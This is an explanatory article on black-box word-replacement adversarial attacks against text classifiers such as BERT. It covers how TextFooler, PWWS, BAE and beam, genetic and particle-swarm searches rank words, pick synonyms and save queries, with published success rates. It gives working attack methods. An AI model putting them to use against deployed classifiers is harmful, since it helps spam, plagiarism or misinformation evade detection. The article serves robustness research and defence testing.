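# Greedy and beam-search word-replacement attacks on language models, and why their edits often read as nonsense

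## What a black-box word-replacement attack is

A black-box word-replacement attack makes a language model give a wrong answer by replacing a few words of its input. "Black-box" means that the attacker can send texts to the model and read its output, but can't see its weights or anything else inside it. Most of the research concerns text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate email. The attacks do well on the usual measure, which is how often they change the model's answer, but the edited texts often read badly, and some no longer mean what the original meant.

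*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an example attack on the review "Perfect performance by the actor". The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, adapted to judge the sentiment of reviews. It returns a probability for each label, and it gave this review a 99% probability of being positive. The TextFooler attack then changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the classifier gave the new version a 100% probability of being negative.

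The classifier is the victim model, each text the attacker sends to it is a query, and each swapped word is an edit. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong but people would still get it right. An edited text is valid if people still give it the original label. For example, "Spotless performance by the actor" is valid because people still read it as positive, whereas a classifier that called "Terrible performance by the actor" negative would be correct, so that edit would not be valid.

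Black-box attackers differ in how much information they get from the victim model. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's design, parameters or training data but sees its predictions and confidence scores. This score access helps a great deal because the attacker can tell that an edit helped even when the predicted label stays the same. If an edit lowers the positive score from 99% to 80%, an attacker with score access sees the drop, while one with label-only access sees "positive" both times. *LBA* (2026) describes an attack that works with label-only access and a limited number of queries. In *SEP-Attack* (2026), the attacker prepares edited texts using a set of stand-in models, then tries a handful of them on the victim.

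### The four parts of an attack

All these attacks come apart into the same four pieces: a goal, a set of allowed replacements, some filters and a search.

Write x for the original text and x' for the edited one. The victim F takes a text and returns the label with the highest probability. The usual goal is then

F(x') ≠ F(x),

where x is a text that the victim labels correctly to begin with. An attacker can also aim for one particular wrong label, or, against a translation model, try to change every word of the translation.

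The allowed replacements amount to a candidate list for each word. For "delicious", one attack's list includes "yummy", "scrumptious" and "tasty".

A filter is an automatic test C_i(x, x') that compares the edited text x' with the original x and accepts or rejects the edit, usually by checking a number against a threshold. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) use a language model that assigns a probability P to any text, and they accept an edit only if |log P(x') − log P(x)| stays below a fixed bound. They use this test because an edit that turns a sentence into gibberish should make it much less probable.

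The attacker wants to build an x' from allowed replacements such that F(x') ≠ F(x) and every constraint C_i(x, x') holds. The search is the procedure for finding such an x'.

The goal does not involve a human reader, so "Terrible performance by the actor" meets it. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that x' has the same true label as x. The attack does not check this directly. It relies on the candidate lists and filters to preserve the label, and if they are lax, it will count many "successes" in which the victim classified x' correctly.

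Splitting attacks into parts also helps in interpreting published success rates. TextAttack, a paper and software package, rebuilds 16 published attacks from interchangeable parts, and many of these attacks share most of their parts. A new attack often changes both the search and the filters. As Yoo and colleagues point out, looser filters leave more texts to choose from, so the success rate goes up even if the search is no better.

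### Why the attacker has to search

One might ask why anybody needs a clever search when the attacker could just try everything. Suppose the text has W words and each word has T possible replacements. Each position then has T + 1 options, the original word or one of the T others, and the choices multiply. Leaving out the one combination that changes nothing, the number of edited texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1.

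For the five-word review with ten replacements per word, this comes to 161,050 texts, which a patient attacker could get through. For a review of 20 words, it is about 6.7 × 10^20, which would take about 21 million years at a million queries a second. For a review of 215 words, the count has 224 digits. Limiting the attacker to at most four edits in the 20-word review still leaves about 50 million texts.

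The filters throw out many of these texts, but only after each one has been generated and tested. So every practical attack searches a tiny part of the space and uses the victim's output to decide where to search next. Attacks commonly try to raise the score 1 − F_y(x'), where F_y is the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label y. TextFooler, which works through the words in order of their importance to the victim's prediction, needed an average of only 166 queries per text against BERT on reviews of about 20 words. Because this kind of search skips most of the possible texts, it may miss a better x', including one that reads well.

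### Why text has no invisible change

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where the original and altered pictures can look identical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed how the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled a picture by shifting each of the picture's values by 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They used the sign of the gradient to move each value up or down, whichever increased the model's error.

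Such small steps work because the input has so many values. In a simple linear model, their total effect is roughly ε × m × n, where ε is the size of each step, m is the average size of the model's weights and n is the number of input values. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so steps too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

A short review allows nothing like this, because it has perhaps 20 words and the smallest possible step is to change one of them. Language models turn words into vectors of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model could compute the ideal small shift to the vector for "perfect", but the shifted vector would almost certainly not match any real word. The attacker has to choose an actual word instead, and the reader will see the change. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial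 Examples* that in text, "all changes are perceptible".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes an attack that changed only one letter. A stricter variant of TextFooler took a review that began "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" and changed "film" to "films", which reversed BERT's classification of the review. A reader who compares the two versions still spots the edit at once.

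It is also hard to measure the size of an edit. With images, an attacker can limit the change to each pixel and be fairly sure that the picture will look the same. Kuleshov and colleagues note that no equally simple distance exists between two sentences. Counting changed letters doesn't work, because "perfect" is only two letters away from its opposite, "imperfect", but much further from "spotless", which means nearly the same thing. Some papers still use the image definition. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines a small perturbation with the same kind of formula that image researchers use, but in practice relies on synonyms to keep the change small.

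### The four requirements

If every edit is visible, researchers have to decide which ones to accept. Morris and colleagues group the criteria in the literature into four requirements, and illustrate each with an edit that violates it in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

The first requirement is that the edit should keep the meaning, so "summer's" cannot become "winter's". The second is that it should add no grammatical errors; "Shall I compares thee" adds one. The third is that the two texts should share most of their characters, and "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" changes too many. (Attacks that replace whole words more often limit the share of words they change.) The last is that readers should not believe a computer has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and means the same thing, but the first recorded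 use of "gonna" dates from 1806, and anyone who knows the sonnet will suspect that the line has been changed.

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, because a teacher will read the essay. People who download a pirated document know that somebody has tampered with it and don't mind, as long as they can follow it. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since one that would pass in a child's homework could look strange in an academic paper.

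An edit that preserves meaning can still be invalid, because it can change the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" does this. In sentiment analysis, edits that preserve the meaning usually preserve the label too, and most papers use preserved meaning as a stand-in for validity. Morris and colleagues classify synonym attacks such as TextFooler as aiming to satisfy all four requirements, but readers in their study often judged that the edited texts did not.

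### A short history

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) described the first attack in this line in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. It was not black-box, because it used the internals of its target, a small network that classified film reviews. The reviews averaged 71 words, and changing about 9 words in each was enough to make the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews it was trained on. One result was "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The researchers left grammar to future work.

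Two attacks published in 2018 needed only the victim model's output scores. Kuleshov and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms one at a time, each time choosing the replacement that most helped to fool the model. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve a population of edited texts. They made a classifier label a scathing review as positive, largely by changing "terrible" to "horrific". In 2019, Ren and colleagues published PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and Jin and colleagues published TextFooler.

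In 2020, attacks began to use masked language models, which learn to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, and Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, both let BERT propose the replacements, so that the new word should at least fit its sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem they wanted to fix with the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises", which TextFooler changed to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is normal English, though the praise is weaker. BAE can also insert new words beside the existing ones. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) replaces and inserts words too, and adds a way to merge two neighbouring words into one.

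The table sorts six of these attacks by their parts, mainly as TextAttack implements them. The goal is the same throughout: any wrong label.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Main filters | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together | Similarity of averaged word vectors; language-model probability | Greedy, over all words at each step |
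| Alzantot and colleagues | The same vectors | Word distance; language model; share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | WordNet | None listed beyond leaving stop words alone | Greedy, in a ranked order of words |
| TextFooler | The same vectors as the first two | Word distance; part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, in a ranked order of words |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | Sentence similarity; part of speech | Greedy, in a ranked order of words |
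| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | Sentence similarity; number of words changed | Greedy, in a ranked order of words |

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, called attacks that modify individual words or characters the predominant type. The older attacks are still used to test defenses. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect attacked texts, tests it on TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the stricter variant of TextFooler. The models attacked in the founding papers are more dated. The BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

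### The datasets

Nearly all of these experiments use the same few datasets of labelled texts. The average text lengths below come from Jin and colleagues.

- MR: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, about 20 words each.
- IMDB: whole film reviews, positive or negative, about 215 words.
- Yelp: customer reviews of businesses, about 152 words, where one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive.
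- AG News: the title and description of a news article, about 43 words, with four topics to choose from (world, sports, business, and science and technology).
- SNLI: pairs of sentences derived from image captions, about 8 words each, where the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

In SNLI, unlike the other datasets, replacing a word with a close synonym can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the first sentence describes a kid in a red hat who is running, and the second, "A kid is running", follows from it. If an attack changes the second sentence to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy. The same swap would almost never change the correct answer for a film review.

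## How greedy search ranks words and replaces them

A greedy search makes the best edit it can find at each step, without revisiting earlier ones. TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack first rank the words by how much the victim model's output depends on them. They then work down the ranking, replacing one word at a time until the label changes or the words run out. A good ranking reduces the number of queries and edits, and fewer edits mean fewer odd words in the text.

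### Measuring a word's importance

To find out how much a word matters, the attacker takes it out of the text and sees what happens to the score. The importance of a word w is

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w),

which is the drop in the probability of the correct label y when w is missing. If the victim gives a review a 96% probability of being negative, and 71% once "contrived" is gone, the importance of "contrived" is 0.25. Ranking a whole text this way takes one query per word, plus one for the original.

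For TextFooler, Jin and colleagues add a second case. If deleting w changes the victim's answer to a wrong label z, they also count the rise in the probability of z:

I(w) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)] + [F_z(x without w) − F_z(x)].

With only two labels, the probabilities add up to one, so the second bracket equals the first and the importance doubles. The doubling never changes the ranking, because a word whose deletion flips the label already causes a bigger drop than any word whose deletion doesn't. The extra term can change the ranking only with three or more labels, as in AG News or SNLI.

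The attacker can also mask the word instead of deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word so that the other words keep their positions. The two methods do about equally well. Yoo and colleagues ran both against BERT on MR with the same replacements and filters, and each succeeded on 53.6% of the reviews, with 59 queries per success for deletion and 58 for masking.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object that both methods change the meaning of the text. The attacker can't tell whether the score changed because the word mattered or because the new text means something different. For example, deleting "contrived" from "impossibly contrived situations" leaves "impossibly situations", and the broken grammar might change the score of a classifier trained on normal reviews.

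Testing words one at a time can also underrate words with similar meanings. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", the classifier may rate it just as negative when either one is removed, so both get a low importance score. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also tries estimating importance with LIME, which removes many random combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

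Ranking words by querying the model is crude, but it compares well with ranking that uses the model's internals. Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by the victim model's gradients, which a black-box attacker can't see. Deletion and masking did as well as gradient ranking or better in 12 of 15 experiments.

### PWWS: trying the replacements first

A word can strongly affect the victim model's prediction and still be useless to the attacker if none of its synonyms changes the score. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) therefore tests the replacements before deciding the order in which to replace words.

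Ren and colleagues start by masking each word to get its saliency S_i, which is the same kind of score drop as above. For each word they then query the victim with every synonym in turn and keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. If that drop is ΔP_i, the word's place in the order depends on

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k).

The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one. The attack sorts the words by H and replaces them with their chosen synonyms one at a time until the label changes. It chooses each synonym using the original text and doesn't check whether that synonym is still the best one after earlier edits.

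Saliency affects the PWWS ranking less than the method's name suggests. The saliencies of two words in the same text can differ by at most 1, so one word's weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. In an invented example, masking "terrible" lowers the score by 0.40, and replacing it with its best synonym lowers the score by 0.10. For "plot", the drops are 0.05 and 0.20. "Terrible" then has e^0.35, or about 1.4, times the weight of "plot", but its best synonym lowers the score only half as much. PWWS therefore replaces "plot" first, whereas a ranking by masking alone would start with "terrible".

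Ren and colleagues compared this order with simpler ones by attacking a convolutional network on IMDB. PWWS cut the network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5% and replaced 3.8% of the words. Ordering the words by saliency alone cut accuracy to 9.6% and replaced 14.4% of the words, which was hardly better than going from left to right (10.0% and 15.1%). In this experiment, most of the benefit of the PWWS order came from trying out the synonyms before ranking the words.

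The order in which an attack replaces words can greatly affect how the text reads. In one negative review, PWWS flipped the label by changing a single number in the reviewer's rating of "1/10". When it ranked words by saliency alone, the attack needed 16 replacements in the same review. These turned "small love story" into "belittled passion taradiddle" and produced the phrase "go blow my nozzle".

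### TextFooler line by line

TextFooler uses the cheaper ranking by deletion and leaves the replacements for later. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues give runs as follows.

1. Query the victim with each word deleted in turn, and sort the words by importance.
2. Drop the stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when". The list in TextAttack also contains "no", "not" and "never", so its version of the attack can't swap out a negation.
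3. Take the most important word that remains and list up to 50 near neighbours, which are the words with the most similar word vectors, as long as they pass a similarity threshold.
4. Throw out the neighbours that are a different part of speech, then those that change the meaning of the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score.
5. Put each surviving candidate into the text and query the victim.
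6. If any candidates change the label, pick the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop.
7. If none do, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, provided that it lowers it at all. Go back to step 3 with the next word.

The attack visits each word only once, so it fails on a text if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

Similarity to the original affects the choice between surviving candidates only in step 6. Step 7 uses only the victim model's score, so an odd word that lowers the probability by 0.20 is chosen over a perfect synonym that lowers it by 0.19.

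### A worked example

Jin and colleagues show what TextFooler did to this sentence from MR, which a recurrent network had classified as negative:

"The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

The network classified the edited version as positive:

"The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

They give only the two texts, so the order of the edits, the probabilities and the rejected candidates in the table below are invented. Suppose the network initially gives the review a 96% probability of being negative.

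| Word, in order of importance | Drop when deleted | Probability of "negative" with each candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.25 | engineered 0.78, fabricated 0.84, artificial 0.90 | engineered |
| totally | 0.16 | fully 0.61, completely 0.69, utterly 0.80 | fully |
| situations | 0.10 | cases 0.41, circumstances 0.46, conditions 0.55 | circumstances |

The sentence has 12 words, so the ranking takes 12 queries, plus one for the original sentence. The attack skips the stop words "The", "in", "are" and "from", which leaves eight words it can replace. "Contrived" ranks first. None of its three candidate replacements changes the label, so the attack keeps "engineered", which has the lowest score, and moves to the next word.

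The attack tries the candidates for "totally" in the text that already contains "engineered", so their scores include the effect of the first edit. Again none of them changes the label, and the attack keeps "fully". Two candidates for "situations" bring the probability below 50%. "Cases" gives the lower score, but the text with "circumstances" is closer to the original (say a similarity of 0.93 against 0.88), so the attack picks "circumstances" and stops, having used 22 queries.

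A greedy search can also make unnecessary edits. "Engineered circumstances" might have been enough without replacing "totally", but TextFooler cannot check this because it never undoes an edit.

### What TextFooler achieved in 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
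| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. In a 20-word review, changing 16.7% of the words means changing three or four. Older networks did even worse. A convolutional network got every IMDB review wrong after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words.

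TextFooler was least effective on a fake news dataset, where it reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. It could easily make the model classify a real article as fake, but the reverse was much harder.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler beat the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues on IMDB, with a success rate of 99.7% versus 97.0% and 5.1% of words changed versus 14.7%. But the two attacks use different filters, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the search. Yoo and colleagues criticise the comparison for not accounting for the filters.

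Researchers still use this method. *SEEM* (2025) applies it to systems that choose which software tool to use for a task. The attack masks or deletes each word in a tool's description, ranks the words by how much this affects the system's choice, and edits the highest-ranked words first.

### Trying every word at every step

The attack of Kuleshov and colleagues runs a full greedy search instead of using ranking as a shortcut. At each step it tries every candidate for every remaining word, makes the single best edit, and then repeats the search for the next edit.

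Suppose a text has W words with T candidates each. A ranked greedy search needs W queries for the ranking and at most W × T for the replacements, so its cost grows with W × T. A full greedy search needs W × T queries for the first edit, (W − 1) × T for the second, and so on. If it has to change every word, the total is

T × W(W + 1)/2,

which grows with W² × T. With ten candidates per word, the worst case for a 20-word review is 220 queries for the ranked search and 2,100 for the full one. For a 200-word review, it is 2,200 against 201,000. Most attacks stop long before this, but the gap still widens as texts get longer.

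Yoo and colleagues measured how much the extra queries help. The figures below are for BERT, with replacements from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. The query counts are averages per successful attack. The share of words changed covers only texts that every search attacked successfully.

| Search | MR: success | MR: queries | MR: words changed | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Yelp: words changed |
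|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 53.6% | 59 | 7.7% | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| Ranked by masking | 53.6% | 58 | 7.8% | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% |
| PWWS | 73.6% | 205 | 6.2% | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% |
| Random order | 48.8% | 49 | 9.9% | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |
| Full greedy | 78.6% | 214 | 6.1% | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% |

On Yelp, full greedy search used ten times as many queries as ranking by deletion and changed half as many words. Its edited reviews were also closer to normal English by one automatic measure, perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Measured with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, perplexity rose by 23% with full greedy search and by 46% with ranking by deletion. So some of the strangeness of these texts comes from attackers limiting their queries.

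PWWS has to try every replacement once, so it uses many more queries than the other ranking methods. It used more queries than full greedy search in eight of the 15 experiments, and across all 15, full greedy search had a success rate 2.5% higher on average. Yoo and colleagues therefore doubt that PWWS is worth using. That seems a little harsh for long texts, since on Yelp PWWS needed about a third as many queries as full greedy search and succeeded slightly more often.

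The best search also depends on the query budget. On MR and Yelp, the ranked searches did well within a few queries, and full greedy search overtook them as the budget grew. On SNLI, where texts are very short, ranking could waste queries. With strict filters, so few candidates survived that full greedy search needed only 7 queries per success, while ranking by deletion needed 22.

### How much the order matters

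To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on randomly chosen words and kept the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 68.3% with random words and to 11.5% with ranked words. The corresponding figures were 80.8% and 12.5% on AG News, and 59.2% and 4.0% on SNLI. They concluded that the attack doesn't work without the ranking.

Random order does much better in the table above. On MR it succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, only about five percentage points below ranking by deletion. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues limited the number of edits, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. An attack that takes words in random order will often succeed eventually, but it changes more of the text.

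On the longer Yelp reviews, the random order did lose about 20 percentage points. The filters may explain this. They compare the whole edited text with the original, so every edit to an unimportant word uses up some of the difference they allow.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of ordering words on MR. With very strict filters, ranking by deletion succeeded on 17.0% of the reviews and a random order on 16.8%. The order made almost no difference because the average word had fewer than one allowed replacement.

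Berger and colleagues then removed the filters. Ranking by deletion now succeeded on 99.8% of the reviews, with about 148 queries each. They also tried an attack that picked both the words and the replacements at random, kept any change that lowered the score, and repeated the process if necessary. It succeeded on 98.7% of the reviews with only 16 queries each, but changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.4% for the ranked attack. Berger and colleagues concluded that the usual benchmarks are a poor test of search methods because their victim models are too easy to fool and their filters are too strict.

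Random choice works less well on long texts. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the same random attack on whole IMDB reviews, and BERT still classified 62.8% of them correctly. Their own ranked attack reduced this to 11.7%.

### Saving queries

Attackers benefit from using fewer queries because queries can cost money and sending many of them might make the operator suspicious. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimated from Google's prices that a single adversarial example needing 1,000 queries could cost between 50 cents and a dollar.

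On IMDB, TextFooler used 1,134 queries per review against BERT. Ranking takes one query per word and the reviews average 215 words, so about a fifth of the queries went to ranking and the rest to testing replacements. Ranking the words without querying the model would therefore save at most about a fifth of the queries, unless the new order also reduced the number of replacements tested.

*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without querying the target model. It trains a separate network on similar data, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on a film review classifier. The network learns to pick out the few words that another classifier needs to get the label right, and the attack ranks words by the network's scores. On IMDB, this reduced the queries against BERT from 981 to 874, but the attack had to change 22 words per review instead of 19. On the short reviews of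 MR, it did not reduce the number of queries.

An attacker can find an important word with fewer queries by removing many words at once. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) does this with a method similar to binary search. The attacker splits the text in half, queries the victim model without the first half and then without the second, and keeps the half whose removal lowers the score more. Repeating this until one word is left takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for n words. A 215-word review takes about 16 queries, compared with 215 for testing every word. In full attacks, the method saved up to 60% of the queries, with a smaller loss of success.

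The attacker may throw away the half that contains an important word, because the word's effect is subtle or other words in that half cancel it out. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) attributes halving's slightly fewer successful attacks to this loss of context, and generalises the method to split the text into any number of segments.

Like PWWS, the method of Maheshwary and colleagues ranks a word partly by how much its replacements can lower the score, but it saves queries by grouping similar candidates. It puts each synonym into the text, turns the resulting texts into vectors, and notes on which side of five random planes each vector lies. Texts whose vectors fall on the same side of all five planes go into the same group, and the attacker queries only one text from each group. The method then ranks the word by the biggest score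 drop among the queried texts, multiplied by an importance weight from a separate model trained on other data.

Against BERT on IMDB, this took 563 queries per review, compared with 1,584 for PWWS. The success rate fell from 97.5% to 96.4%, and the share of words changed rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. With the words in random order, the attack took even fewer queries, 508, but it succeeded on only 90.5% of the reviews and changed 13.3% of the words.

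An attacker who has many texts to edit can also learn from earlier queries, including the failed ones. Li and Yang fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that predicts from the words in a query whether it fooled the victim. The attack then uses the model's coefficients to rank the words in the next text. It also narrows down the replacements. If moving from one word's vector to another's has just lowered the score a lot, the attack next tries synonyms whose vectors lie in a similar direction from the new word's.

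Together, these changes cut TextFooler's queries on IMDB from 1,134 to 404, with almost the same accuracy after the attack and the same share of words changed. The learned ranking alone cut queries to 430. Ranking by deletion uses only about 215 queries, so the learned ranking must have shortened the replacement stage too. On AG News, queries fell from 357 to 188, but the share of words changed rose from 22.0% to 26.6%.

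BufferSearch, by Lv and colleagues, keeps TextFooler's ranking but uses fewer queries in the replacement stage. It records how much each replacement lowered the score in earlier attacks. When the same word comes up again in a text with the same label, it uses a statistical test to drop the candidates that lowered the score little, and queries only the rest. This took 32.6% fewer queries than TextFooler on average. For BERT on MR, queries fell from 145 to 86 per review, while accuracy after the attack was 10.5% instead of 9.5%. The first time a word comes up, the attacker has no record of it and must try the full candidate list.

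## Beam search and other searches that keep several texts

A greedy search works on a single text and never undoes an edit, so it can miss a better result that starts from a different edit. An attacker who can make more queries can keep several partly edited texts and drop the weaker ones later. Beam search keeps the best few texts at each step, while genetic search and particle swarm search keep a larger population and mix the edits of its members. The extra queries usually raise the success rate somewhat above that of full greedy search, but they do little to improve how the edited texts read.

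### How beam search works

The beam width, b, is the number of texts that the search keeps. Yoo and colleagues give the algorithm as follows.

1. Start with a beam that contains only the original text.
2. For each text in the beam, try every allowed replacement for every word that is still unchanged, and query the victim with each result.
3. Take the text with the lowest probability for the correct label. If it fools the victim, return it and stop.
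4. Otherwise, keep the b texts with the lowest probabilities and go back to step 2. Give up when no allowed replacements are left.

With b = 1, this is full greedy search. If several texts succeed at once, step 3 returns the one that affects the victim most, regardless of how readable it is.

An invented example shows the effect of keeping a second text in the beam. Suppose an attacker can make three edits to a review, A, B and C, each to a different word. The attack succeeds when the probability of the correct label falls below 0.5.

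| Edits made | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.40 |
| A, B and C | 0.45 |

Full greedy search first makes edit A because it results in the lowest probability of the three. It then adds C, which brings the probability to 0.60, and finally B, which brings it to 0.45. The attack succeeds with three edits.

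A beam of two keeps both A and B after the first step. In the second step it tries all the pairs that include either of them, finds that B and C together give 0.40, and stops with two edits. The best attack leaves out A, the strongest single edit, and includes C, which does almost nothing alone. Both searches take six queries after the one for the original text, provided that the beam search treats "A then B" and "B then A" as the same text.

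The search finds this pair only because B came second. If a fourth edit had lowered the probability to 0.72, it would have taken B's place, and the search would not have tried B with C at the next step. A wider beam can do worse than a narrow one, because texts that score better at one step can push out the text that would have led to success. If a single edit is enough to fool the victim, the beam width makes no difference, since every width tries the same texts in the first step.

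For a text with W words and T candidates per word, the first step takes W × T queries. After that the search has up to b texts to expand, so the second step takes up to b × (W − 1) × T queries, the third b × (W − 2) × T, and so on. If the attack has to change every word, the total is

W × T + b × T × W(W − 1)/2,

which grows with b × W² × T. For a 20-word review with ten candidates per word, a beam of eight could need 15,400 queries, about seven times as many as full greedy search.

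Real attacks rarely get that far. Against BERT on MR, with replacements from HowNet, beam search with a width of eight averaged 632 queries per successful attack, compared with 214 for full greedy search. The gap is much wider on long texts when the first few edits don't change the model's prediction. On Yelp, with a stricter set of replacements, beam search needed 5,546 queries, compared with 810 for full greedy search.

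### Genetic search and particle swarm search

A genetic search imitates natural selection. Alzantot and colleagues start with a population of 60 texts, each a copy of the original with one edit. The attack makes each edit by picking a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and replacing it with the candidate that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The attack then creates a new generation. It keeps the best text unchanged and fills the other 59 places with "children" of two parents each. It picks the parents at random, with better odds for texts that do more to fool the victim. Each child takes every word from one parent or the other at random, then receives one more edit. The attack stops when a text succeeds or after 20 generations. In the example above, a parent with edit B and a parent with edit C could have a child with both, and the attack would succeed.

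Mixing texts in this way can let through a child that would fail the filters, even if both parents passed, because the filters never checked its edits together. Yoo and colleagues found that the original versions of genetic search and particle swarm search did not check the mixed text, so they added that check. If a child fails in their genetic search, the attack retries the mix up to 20 times and then uses one of the parents instead.

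Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic search with a simpler attack that repeatedly applied the same kind of edit to a single text. On IMDB, the genetic search succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words, while the simpler attack succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. But the simpler attack chose words at random instead of ranking them by importance, so this comparison is weak evidence about greedy attacks such as TextFooler.

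In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) adapted particle swarm optimization, a method modelled on flocks of birds. The attack again keeps 60 texts, each starting with one random edit. It records the best version of each text so far and the best text in the whole swarm. In each round, a text may copy some words from its own best version and some from the swarm's best text. It is more likely to copy from its own best version early on, which spreads the search out, and from the swarm's best text later. The text may then receive another random edit, but the chance of this falls as more of its words change and reaches zero once half are different.

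Zang and colleagues combined several searches with several sources of replacements. Against BERT on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the greedy search from PWWS had a success rate of 56.2% with replacements from word vectors and 74.8% with replacements from HowNet. Particle swarm search raised these rates to 74.4% and 91.2%, respectively. Switching the greedy search from word vectors to HowNet therefore helped about as much as keeping the vectors and switching to particle swarm search. HowNet offered about 11 replacements per word on this dataset, and the vectors about three.

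### The same replacements and filters for every search

Yoo and colleagues ran the fullest comparison. They attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on film reviews, Yelp reviews and SNLI, with three combinations of replacements and filters. Within each combination, every search had the same texts to choose from and no limit on queries.

The strictest combination takes its replacements from counter-fitted word vectors, which TextFooler also uses. A new word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the old one and be the same part of speech. The edited text must also score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely two texts match. The HowNet combination keeps the part-of-speech and BERTScore tests but drops the word-similarity test, because some HowNet words may have no vector. Yoo and colleagues assume that HowNet's replacements are similar enough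 in meaning because the database was carefully compiled.

The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp. All columns except the last are for the counter-fitted vectors. The figures for words changed and perplexity cover only the texts that every search attacked successfully.

| Search | Success | Queries per success | Words changed | Rise in perplexity | Success with HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
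| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% | 47.2% | 91.9% |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% | 21.5% | 93.2% |
| Beam of 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 3.3% | 20.7% | 95.0% |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% | 20.1% | 95.6% |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% | 33.9% | 89.3% |
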